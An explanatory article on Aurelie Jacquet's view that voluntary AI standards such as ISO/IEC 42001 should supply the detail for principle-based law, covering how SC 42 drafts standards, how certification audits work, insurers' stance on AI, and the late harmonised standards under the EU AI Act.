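# Aurelie Jacquet on how AI standards interact with law and regulation

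## Aurelie Jacquet's position and what an AI standard is

Aurelie Jacquet is a former litigator and financial-markets compliance specialist who chairs the committee through which Australia helps write international standards for artificial intelligence (AI). A standard in this sense is a document that sets out requirements or guidance agreed by consensus among the members of a recognised standards body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Jacquet examines how these voluntary standards can support binding law and the organisations that must obey it.

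Jacquet would write the law as broad principles and use standards to supply the detail. Jacquet argues that prescriptive laws, which spell out exactly what to do, are hard to amend and fit badly with a technology that keeps changing. Laws based on principles last better but leave organisations unsure how to comply. The standards would name the controls, which are specific measures that manage a risk, such as monitoring a model's performance after release. An independent body can then certify that the controls are in place, which gives people some grounds for deciding whether to use the system. Because countries will go on passing different laws, a standard that several of them share also lets an organisation use the same practices and evidence in each, which people in the field call interoperability.

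Jacquet explained most of this in a 24 March 2026 interview with Hammond-Errey (2026) on the podcast *Technology and Security*. An earlier profile, Standards Australia's *Aurelie Jacquet*, records the same belief that standards help organisations put AI principles into practice. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC)'s *AI governance and standards* (2025) also presents standards as a means of addressing broad principles, including those in legislation. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) view standards more favourably than most academics do, concluding that they are not a cure-all but a vital opportunity if the people involved act with some urgency.

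### Where the views come from

Jacquet studied law in France and Australia and, according to Standards Australia, practised in financial services for more than 18 years. Some of her legal work was in international arbitration, where the parties to a cross-border dispute can choose the forum and the governing law. Consistent with that experience, she does not expect laws to converge. She told Technology and Security, "I've never seen the world adopting one regulation ever".

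Around the 2008 financial crisis, Jacquet worked in compliance, overseeing algorithmic traders, who used software to place orders on the market. A firm that did not monitor its algorithm could only piece together what had happened afterwards. Firms also needed a fail-safe to replace an algorithm that went wrong with something safer, and they could expect questions from the regulator about any trade they could not justify. Jacquet wants anyone who deploys AI to adopt the same habits. She points out that most organisations outside finance have never had them, and instead released a product and waited for customer feedback.

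Algorithmic traders faced a regulatory backlash after the crisis. According to Standards Australia, this persuaded Jacquet that internationally recognised best practice, if it came early enough, could separate good actors from bad and perhaps prevent such a reaction. This is slightly at odds with the view of standards as a support for law, because it also makes them a way for an industry to avoid stricter law.

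Jacquet's work in privacy left her distrustful of principles that come without instructions. She recalled that organisations found it very hard to implement guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on how to explain the use of people's data, which offered four or five approaches for different kinds of people. She told Technology and Security that with privacy principles in general, "you didn't know where to go". *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a research paper she co-wrote, similarly argues that without guidance on best practice, AI ethics principles leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms".

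The European Commission appointed Jacquet in 2021 as an expert for its international outreach on AI, according to the speaker biographies in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June*. She has also worked on AI risk, accountability and incidents for the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. The Australian Government's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists her among twelve people the government chose to advise on testing, transparency and accountability. She also sits on the New South Wales committee that assesses the state's AI projects.

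Jacquet also runs a consulting firm, Ethical AI Consulting, whose clients include Fortune 500 companies and members of the ASX 20, the twenty largest companies on the Australian exchange. In the interview, Jacquet described recent work with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on a published set of best practices for teams that build AI, and with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia on a report about its use of AI. According to Standards Australia, she also co-chaired an effort to build an accredited certification programme for AI in lending. Jacquet therefore helps write the standards and advises companies on the practices they describe, and consultants like her get more work if more organisations adopt standards. These roles are public, and they are how she knows what goes wrong inside companies, but they are also a good reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain from the adoption of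 standards.

### Who writes AI standards, and how

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology. In 2017 that committee set up a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, known as SC 42. Its members are countries, and each takes part through its national standards body, which usually convenes a committee of local experts to decide the country's comments and votes. Australia's committee is IT-043, under Standards Australia, and Jacquet has chaired it since December 2018.

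A standard begins as a proposal for new work. If enough countries support the proposal and offer experts, a working group drafts the text and an editor manages it. The draft then goes to the national committees for comment, and the working group revises it, often several times. Every country has one vote, whatever its size. Under the shared rules of ISO and IEC, a full international standard passes its formal ballot if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Consensus therefore means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a point of substance, and it does not require unanimity.

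After publication, each national body decides whether to adopt the text. Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, in February 2024 (Mitchell, 2024, *Australia adopts pioneering standard for AI management*). Adoption gives the document a local name, with the prefix "AS", and some official standing, but does not oblige any Australian company to follow it.

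SC 42's output has grown quickly. In *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI*, Johnson and Bowman (2021) counted nine finished standards and 33 member states in November 2021. According to Standards Australia (2025), SC 42 had published 39 standards and was developing 45 more by its plenary in Sydney on 20–24 October 2025, which more than 180 experts were expected to attend. Jacquet said at the time that Australia's experts had worked with 49 other countries since 2017, on matters from data quality and bias to the testing of AI systems.

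Individual standards can still be slow to develop. Johnson and Bowman argue that standards bodies can create and adjust norms faster than governments can, and Jacquet's case relies on a similar claim. But Standards New Zealand's *Manage risk and maximise opportunity* quotes an account that dates the ISO/IEC 42001 project to the founding of SC 42 in 2017, six years before publication. Counting from the committee's founding makes the project look longer, but the European Union took only about three years to get its AI Act from proposal to adoption. Revising a standard may well be easier than amending a statute.

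Two of Jacquet's main reasons for preferring this forum are that each country has one vote and that ISO has a record of reaching consensus on complicated questions. The voting rule does not determine who represents each country or who drafts the standards. According to biographies that ISO/IEC JTC 1 published while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft, the standard's project editor worked for Microsoft. Another Microsoft employee was among the chairs of Germany's AI committee and edited standards on AI risk management and impact assessment, and an Intel director chaired the American committee. Public bodies also took part. An official of Germany's accreditation body led the work on ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify AI management systems. Johnson and Bowman warn that "pay for play" arrangements, in which participants have to pay fees, can shut out groups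 without the money and so weaken the legitimacy that consensus is supposed to supply. AWS and Microsoft both sponsored the Sydney plenary, which shows that they can afford to be present but not that they influenced the text of any standard.

### Principle, standard, guidance, statute, certificate

Much of the argument about AI standards goes wrong because people use one word for several different things. The table separates five of them.

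| | What it is | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad aim | Governments, international bodies, companies | Not by itself | Fairness, one of the eight principles in Australia's AI Ethics Framework |
| Standard | Requirements or guidance that rest on consensus | A recognised standards body | Only if a law or contract makes it binding | ISO/IEC 42001 |
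| Government guidance | Official advice on good practice | A ministry or regulator | Not by itself | Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard |
| Statute | Law | A legislature | Yes | The EU AI Act |
| Certificate | Written confirmation, after an audit, that something meets stated requirements | An independent certification body | No; it is evidence | A certificate that a bank's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 |

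The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) is advice, so it belongs in the guidance row despite its title. A government department issued it, and no international ballot of national committees approved it. Bennett (2025) explains in *Understanding Australia's AI Governance Risk and Assurance Framework* that the government has since moved on to a newer document, the Guidance for AI Adoption. The law firm Lander & Rogers describes another Australian plan, called "AI Standards", which would include requirements for data centres' power and water use and restrictions on training AI with Australian copyright material. These "AI Standards" have little in common with the work of SC 42.

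American AI companies have added another sense of the word "standard". Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports on a plan that grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers and investment firms regulate themselves. Such a body would supervise its own industry, whereas SC 42 writes documents and has no supervisory power. Scholars also use the word loosely. *Strategies harmonizing AI frameworks*, a book chapter, allows for standards that are voluntary or mandatory and designed by governments, regulators or industry consortia. That breadth is reasonable for a survey, but Jacquet's claims about consensus and equal votes only make sense for the narrower kind of standard that SC 42 writes.

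A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews by which it runs an activity. The certificate does not show that a particular model is accurate or fair. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar distinction between ISO/IEC 42001, which sets objectives for an organisation, and other standards, which set targets for aspects of the AI system itself. In the interview, Jacquet blurred this distinction when she spoke of certifying that an AI system has the right controls. Anyone who relies on a certificate should first find out whether the auditor examined the management system or the AI system.

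### In what sense a standard is soft law

Legal writers call standards "soft law", meaning rules that are not binding by themselves but shape conduct and can influence binding law. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, a post by an outside contributor to the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), classes guidelines, principles and standards as soft law and predicts that they will shape later regulation. *EU AI Act unpacked #12* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, distinguishes the AI Act from ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's AI principles, which it groups together. Of the categories in the table, principles, standards and government guidance are soft law, statutes are hard law, and certificates are neither because they contain no rules.

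The scholars call what Jacquet describes "soft law", a term Jacquet did not use in the interview. Jacquet did use the word "bridge", but for connections between countries with different rules, not between principles and regulation.

Johnson and Bowman place technical standards at the softer end of the legal spectrum because firms don't have to comply unless domestic or international law incorporates the standard. Firms may still comply to make foreign trade easier or to appeal to a market that values compliance. Rochel classifies AI soft law by who issues it and its potential legal effects, and puts standards that matter in practice in a separate category.

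Jacquet's favourite example of this pull is ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Large buyers routinely ask suppliers whether they comply with it, so suppliers have a strong reason to comply even where no statute mentions the standard. If the buyer then writes compliance into the contract, it becomes a legal duty that a court can enforce like any other term. Jacquet wants buyers of AI to use ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way. Insurance could have a similar effect. Jacquet told Technology and Security that some insurers are already looking at which frameworks help manage AI risk, and raised the possibility that good practice could one day help a company get cover it could not otherwise get.

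There is some precedent for soft law of this kind influencing public policy. Johnson and Bowman found that in nanotechnology, where treaties and statutes were slow to arrive, international standards did more than any other instrument to fill the gaps and eventually influenced national policymaking. They also found that a limited number of players wrote those standards, many of them while shaping the field's governance in other international forums.

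## How a standard turns a principle into a control that can be audited

An auditor cannot check a company against a principle as broad as "fairness". To follow ISO/IEC 42001, a company has to work out what could go wrong with its AI, choose controls, and keep records that an outsider can inspect. Much of Jacquet's case rests on this process, which gives auditors something to check but leaves the company to make many of the decisions that outsiders care about most.

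### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's unaltered edition of the international standard, has seven clauses of requirements. An organisation must consider what its AI systems are for and whether it develops, supplies or uses them. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Other clauses cover planning, resources, daily operation, performance reviews and the correction of faults. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has the same layout, so a company that already follows it can reuse much of its work.

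The planning clause contains most of the substance. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses how likely each risk is and what consequences it would have for the organisation, individuals and society. It must also carry out an impact assessment of how the AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

Next the organisation decides which controls it needs and compares them with the 38 listed in an annex, to check that it has not missed any. The annex covers areas such as data quality, testing, monitoring, suppliers and incident reporting. Many of its controls require the organisation to "define and document" something without specifying the content. The organisation can leave out controls from the annex or add its own, but it must record its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability".

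Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and run quite different controls. A customer who wants to know how much assurance a certificate gives should ask for the statement of applicability, although the standard requires the company to share its list of controls only "as appropriate".

### How an audit proceeds

The organisation audits itself first, and its top management reviews the results. An outside certification body then audits it in two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mostly check documents and whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2 they look for evidence that people do what the documents describe. According to the trade site AI CERTs, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

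The rules for certifiers are in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, only one of which must relate to AI. The audit team must know about bias, impact assessment and the law that applies to AI. During a transition period that runs to 2027, an audit team leader can also qualify with three information security audits instead of three AI audits.

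If a client says that source code, raw data or other records are too sensitive to show, the certifier has to decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access.

### An illustrative example: a bank's lending model

In an invented example, a bank's lending model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. The bank has decided that the gap should never exceed 10 percentage points.

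The bank commits to fairness in its AI policy. Its impact assessment identifies people who could lose access to credit, and its risk criteria set the largest acceptable gap in approval rates at 10 points. The bank selects the controls on testing and monitoring from the annex and writes a procedure for comparing approval rates before release and every month afterwards. The test finds a gap of 15 points, which is above the limit.

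Under the standard's guidance, an organisation whose system misses the organisation's own criteria should reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiency, so the bank is not automatically forbidden to use the model. The bank could retrain the model or send group B's refusals to a human reviewer. Managers could also accept the remaining risk if the people with authority to do so approve it and the bank keeps a record. If the gap appeared only after release, the bank would have to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, and check later whether the fix had worked.

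An auditor would ask to see the criteria, the test results and the record of what the bank did about the 15 points. A bank that found the breach and followed its own procedure could pass, while one that never ran the test should receive a finding of nonconformity, even if its model turned out to be harmless. If the bank had set its limit at 20 points and documented a reason, the same model would have met it. The auditor could challenge a weak reason, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify a limit to use instead.

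The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. Suppose that 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would repay a loan, and that in both groups the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would not. The approval rates come out as before:

- Group A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60
- Group B: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.45

If a bank compared only applicants who would repay, it would find no gap. It would have to estimate who they are, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice between these measures to the bank.

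Whether the gap is lawful is a separate question from whether it falls within the bank's own limit. Depending on the country, a court might ask whether the model relied on a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, or on something that stands in for it, and whether the bank had a good enough reason for using a criterion that hurt one group more. A 15-point gap could be lawful if differences in income and existing debt explained it, and an 8-point gap could be unlawful if it came from using postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity. Closing the gap by giving group B an easier cut-off might also be illegal in some places. The audit records would help show that the bank had looked for the problem, but they could also show that it knew about the gap and went ahead. In her interview with Technology and Security, Jacquet deferred to another expert on discrimination law.

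### Why Jacquet wants controls and not just policies

Jacquet regards an AI policy as a first step. She told Technology and Security that without best practice at the level of controls, "you should not be scaling AI system". She reasons that automation repeats mistakes as efficiently as anything else, so a company that expands its use of AI will also have more incidents.

Some evidence suggests that good intentions about AI are more common than good practice. Davis, a professor of emerging technology at the University of Technology Sydney, cites a 2024 Australian index in which 78% of organisations believed they were developing and deploying AI responsibly, but only 29% were applying practices to that end. These figures support Jacquet's diagnosis, but they don't show that adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would close the gap.

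The emphasis on monitoring comes from Jacquet's years overseeing algorithmic traders. Earlier AI models often performed worse after release, and firms had to know when and why so they could retrain them. Jacquet argues that newer models, which adapt more readily, need monitoring because each change might make them behave in ways the company did not want. ISO/IEC 42001 matches her advice well on this point, since its control on operating an AI system treats performance monitoring as a minimum.

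Jacquet's other lesson from trading, that every system needs a fail-safe, has weaker support in the text. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition mentions a plan to return to an earlier version or turn features off only as an example of what technical documentation can include. A company could probably get certified without the kind of fail-safe Jacquet thinks is essential.

Jacquet also uses trading to explain what may happen when AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, start dealing with each other. Trading algorithms pushed prices up and down by reacting to one another, and she expects shopping agents to do the same to the price of tennis shoes. On an exchange, people could trace who had moved the price because trading was digital. Nobody can do that across ordinary commerce, so Jacquet expects that people will need to record how agents interact and justify what the agents do. ISO/IEC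 42001 has a control for event logs, but each company keeps its own, and one company's logs may not show what another's agent was doing.

People trust things for different reasons, and Jacquet thinks no one can guarantee that they will trust an AI system. But she thinks certification can provide "justified trust", an idea she credits to work in the UK.

Jacquet also said that about three quarters of the AI incidents "we see" happen because people did not understand the requirements of the product or service they were developing. She was explaining why a team should check the legal requirements of a use case before it builds anything. She gave the estimate in conversation and cited no count of incidents. If it is roughly right, the dull early parts of ISO/IEC 42001 may be among the most useful, because they require a company to consider which outside requirements apply to its AI. The company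 would still need someone who knows the law, because the standard does not include, for example, the credit legislation of a bank's country.

### How a certificate gains force without a statute

Certification is optional under ISO/IEC 42001, and companies seek it mainly because someone they want to do business with might ask for it. In the EU, a certificate does not create a legal presumption that an AI system complies with the AI Act, because it covers the organisation's management, while the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to the system.

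ISO/IEC 27001, the precedent Jacquet has in mind, shows how widely a standard with auditable controls can be adopted. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 96,709 certificates for it, covering 179,877 sites. The survey does not list ISO/IEC 42001, which was then about a year old.

Davis gives an economic reason to expect buyers' demands to matter. Sellers of AI know far more about their products than buyers do, and in the short term they profit from keeping it that way. As more businesses adopt a standard and ask their suppliers the same questions, sellers come under pressure to answer, and everyone can find out more easily whether a product is any good.

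Uptake was low at first. In Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*, from 2024, Harm Ellens, a member of Jacquet's committee, estimated from anecdotal evidence that a low single-digit percentage of Australian businesses were preparing for the standard. Large suppliers have since led adoption. AI CERTs reports that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold certificates and that cloud customers now request proof of compliance from new vendors. Public bodies can also be certified: Bureau Veritas, the certification company that published *ISO 42001:2023*, has certified the Dubai Police. But BSI, which also sells certification, urges companies to act "before certification becomes a baseline expectation", which suggests that it isn't one yet.

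Insurance is a less certain source of pressure. Jacquet told Technology and Security that most policies did not mention AI. She hoped insurers would reward good practice, but in 2026 many American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional clauses, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, that exclude harm arising out of generative AI from business liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Insurers may not use every approved form, and one of the people who helped write Verisk's clauses told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

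The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for its directors' and professional insurance, extending to claims about the customer's own AI policies and procedures. Under wording like that, a well-run management system might prevent a claim, but it would not restore the cover.

Some insurers sell cover for AI, and a few look closely at controls. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a $50 million product from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that depends on an audit against AIUC-1, not ISO/IEC 42001. The same paper notes that underwriters of employment liability now demand documented bias controls, which a company following ISO/IEC 42001 would probably find easier to produce. An insurance adviser quoted by Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, described insurers' interest in AI governance as "directional rather than formalized".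 Jacquet made her prediction conditional, which still seems about right. Insurers are beginning to care about controls, but there is little sign that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by itself earns better terms.

### Does a good process make a safe system?

The main objection to relying on ISO/IEC 42001 is that the bank in the example could hold a valid certificate while its model kept refusing people it should have approved. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, distinguishes standards that prescribe procedures from standards that set results a system must achieve. Auditors can verify procedures more easily, but a badly designed procedural standard can turn into box-ticking. ISO's rules for certifiers implicitly reflect this limitation, since they require every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling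 of products, processes or services.

SC 42's other documents provide part of the answer. ISO/IEC TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring how well a model sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment and appeared in 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. A bank that used these documents would have recognised methods for testing its model and assessing who it might harm. An auditor could then ask the bank to explain any departure from those methods, which is more useful than asking only whether it had tested the model.

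The bank would still have to choose its own limit. Schiff points out that the documents on bias and robustness often don't set precise numerical thresholds. It is hard to blame SC 42, since no single gap in approval rates would make sense for every kind of loan in some fifty countries. A regulator that knows one sector could set the threshold, and a certifier could test the product against it. ISO/IEC 42006 leaves room for this by letting a product certification scheme use the management-system certificate, which avoids repeating the same checks. Ellens also told the Standards Australia audience that companies that automate financial recommendations may have to conform to other standards as well.

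It is also unclear whether certified organisations cause less harm. Comparing them with uncertified ones would not settle this, because the early certificate holders include some of the largest technology companies, which differ from other firms in many other ways. A better test would count incidents at similar companies before and after certification, but the companies would have to report incidents in the same way whether or not they were certified.

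## How a voluntary standard gains legal effect under the EU AI Act

Jacquet watched financial regulators respond to new trading technology by giving firms directions and updating those directions as the technology matured. She wants AI law to leave similar room for change, with duties in the statute and detail in standards. She credits Europe with having long worked this way, and told Technology and Security that the European model is "not perfect but it allows for evolution".

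The AI Act borrows an approach that Europe developed for physical products, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) describes. EU law on toys or lifts, for example, sets essential safety requirements and leaves technical standards to describe how a manufacturer can meet them.

Jacquet is less happy that the AI Act is horizontal, meaning it applies across all sectors. She argues that such a law is very hard to implement where other legislation already exists. A company may already have to comply with cybersecurity and data laws, for example.

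Less than four months after the interview, the EU dealt with some of this friction in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation removes most machinery from the AI Act's direct application and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law. For other regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where sector law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that some of the Act's duties can be dropped.

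These changes mostly help makers of physical products. A company that sells hiring software still has to reconcile the AI Act with data protection and discrimination law. But hiring software has no product-safety law of its own, which is a fair argument for having a horizontal law.

### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that supports an EU law and begins with a formal request from the European Commission. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or lending, and those that keep regulated products safe. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

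CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, as SC 42's do. However, CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in formal votes, so they lack the equality that Jacquet values in ISO. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the standards.

After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and an annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements.

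The citation gives the standard legal effect. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that follows a cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the system does not comply. Providers (companies that develop AI systems, or have them developed, and market them under their own name) can still ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance another way.

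Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The standards bodies have missed the deadline twice, giving the Commission grounds to consider this option. But by July 2026 the common specifications were also late, according to the European Union's amending regulation.

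### What the presumption changes for a provider

Article 43 treats a company that sells a system for picking faces out of a crowd differently from one that sells software for ranking job applicants, even though both systems are high-risk.

The face-recognition company can assess its own system only if it has fully applied cited standards, or common specifications, that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority.

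The recruitment company assesses its own compliance whether or not it follows a standard. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. A standard would help it mainly in a dispute. If a regulator doubted the quality of its training data, the company could show that it had followed the cited standard on data, and the regulator would have to explain why that was not enough. Without a standard, the company would have to defend its own method.

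The presumption covers only the AI Act. A rejected applicant could still sue the employer for discrimination, and the court would not have to presume anything in the employer's favour.

Jacquet's case relies on independent certification, but among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and education, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body. A company that follows the standards may release even a biometric system without an outside assessment.

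### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the presumption

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. European standards bodies generally prefer to adopt international texts where they can, but the European Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the seemingly obvious candidate, do not match what the Act requires. The result is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard to support the Act.

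| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Purpose | To manage AI in line with the organisation's own policy and objectives | To meet the AI Act's quality-management duty |
| Choice of content | The organisation selects controls and records its reasons | Article 17 fixes the topics |
| Cited in the Official Journal for the AI Act | No | Yes, since 14 October 2026 |

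The topics in Article 17 include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing and data management, monitoring after sale, and reporting serious incidents to authorities. A provider must cover every topic, unlike the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, which it can leave out, although smaller companies may simplify how they cover some topics.

The two approaches also treat risk differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank in the earlier lending example could settle the matter by raising its own limit. That would not be enough under the AI Act, which is concerned with harm to the applicants. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit either, but it requires the model's provider to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

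A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably already done much of the work needed to comply with the EU AI Act. It can offer its records as evidence, but it must still prove that it complies.

Even EN 18286 may not give providers the full presumption of conformity that its citation suggests. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, which the European Commission described as Articles 9 to 15 in its 2025 request to the standards bodies. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Article 17. The 2026 amendments mention a presumption for that part of the Act too, but in a passage about future standards that would combine the AI Act with sector laws. A lawyer could therefore dispute what a provider gains from following EN 18286. In practice, though, a regulator would find it awkward to fault a quality management system that followed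 a standard the Commission had requested for Article 17, reviewed and cited.

### The standards are late

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was still the only standard cited a week later, when European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was last updated. The others remain in development. Two CEN-CENELEC drafts, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, went to the national bodies for comment in May 2026. *prEN 18282* is listed for publication on 12 January 2027.

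The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both deadlines. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, described the planned standards in 2024, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to start two or three years after the Act. The 2026 amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late standards were one reason, and delays in setting up national authorities were another.

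Companies had warned that the old timetable would not work. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the language-model company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, estimates that implementing a single standard realistically takes 6–12 months and counts about 35 planned standards. Most were due at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, only months before the rules were to apply in August 2026. The companies had an interest in asking for more time, and 23 interviews can't represent a whole industry, but the EU has since accepted that the timetable was unworkable.

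The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If the cybersecurity standard appears on 12 January 2027 and takes as long, the Commission will cite it in mid-April, leaving providers of recruitment and biometric systems about seven and a half months to implement it. That is near the bottom of the range for one standard, and these providers will have several to implement at once. They can save some time by working from drafts, at the risk that the text changes. Without cited standards or common specifications by the deadline, the face-recognition company would need a notified body.

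The standards are voluntary, but White (2026), in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reports that some EU organisations say they cannot comply effectively without them. This supports Jacquet's view that companies need more than principles. It also means a committee of experts can delay a law by finishing its standards late.

The delay counts against another part of Jacquet's argument, that statutes are hard to change and standards can keep up. The Commission proposed the amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and they became law about eight months later, whereas 41 months passed between the first request for standards and the first citation. Postponing a date is much easier than agreeing on how to test whether a system is robust, and JTC 21 may find revisions quicker than first editions. But the EU amended the statute because the standards weren't ready, which is roughly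 the reverse of how the division of labour should work.

Delay also affects which systems the Act will cover. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Each postponement therefore gives companies more time to put systems on the market under the old rules.

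### Who decides what fairness requires

Writing a harmonised standard may require decisions that are only partly technical, such as which of the two fairness measures the bank in the lending example should use. If the standard specified one, banks across the EU would have a strong reason to adopt that definition of fairness.

In a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. Hallensleben (2025), the chair of JTC 21, defends standards in *Generative AI and international standardization*, arguing that they complement regulation and draw their legitimacy from consensus and the inclusion of everyone with a stake, but concedes that there are limits in practice.

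Some groups outside industry do take part. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Trade unions also follow the work, and ETUC publishes a regular bulletin on it, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Consensus among the people who attend is a sensible way to choose a test method, but a weaker basis for deciding how much unequal treatment the law should tolerate, especially if the people affected are mostly absent.

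The better reply to Galvagna is that the standards bodies don't have the last word. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the EU, which has strong reasons to delegate detailed rules to private bodies but also needs to control politically charged rules. They find that the Commission has hard and soft means of influencing the standards bodies and their output. It writes the request, sends officials to the meetings, and can refuse to cite a standard or replace it with common specifications. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard, and courts can decide what the Act means.

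The Commission can answer much of the objection about legitimacy by using these powers. But this creates a problem for Jacquet's model, because the more the Commission shapes a standard's content, the less the standard reflects expert consensus and the harder it is to share with countries that have different laws.

Outsiders struggle to find out how much influence industry has on the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the process had no minutes or list of participants and bound those involved to extensive confidentiality rules. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting. It added that transparency is part of a mandatory code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting, but such a code does not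 tell the public who wrote a clause.

The dispute reached the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She concluded that questions about transparency remained, and considered them important because harmonised standards are part of EU law and could affect fundamental rights. On 27 November, her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to act. Publishing the drafters' names and employers would be an easy first step, and it would let critics and defenders of the process argue from the same facts.

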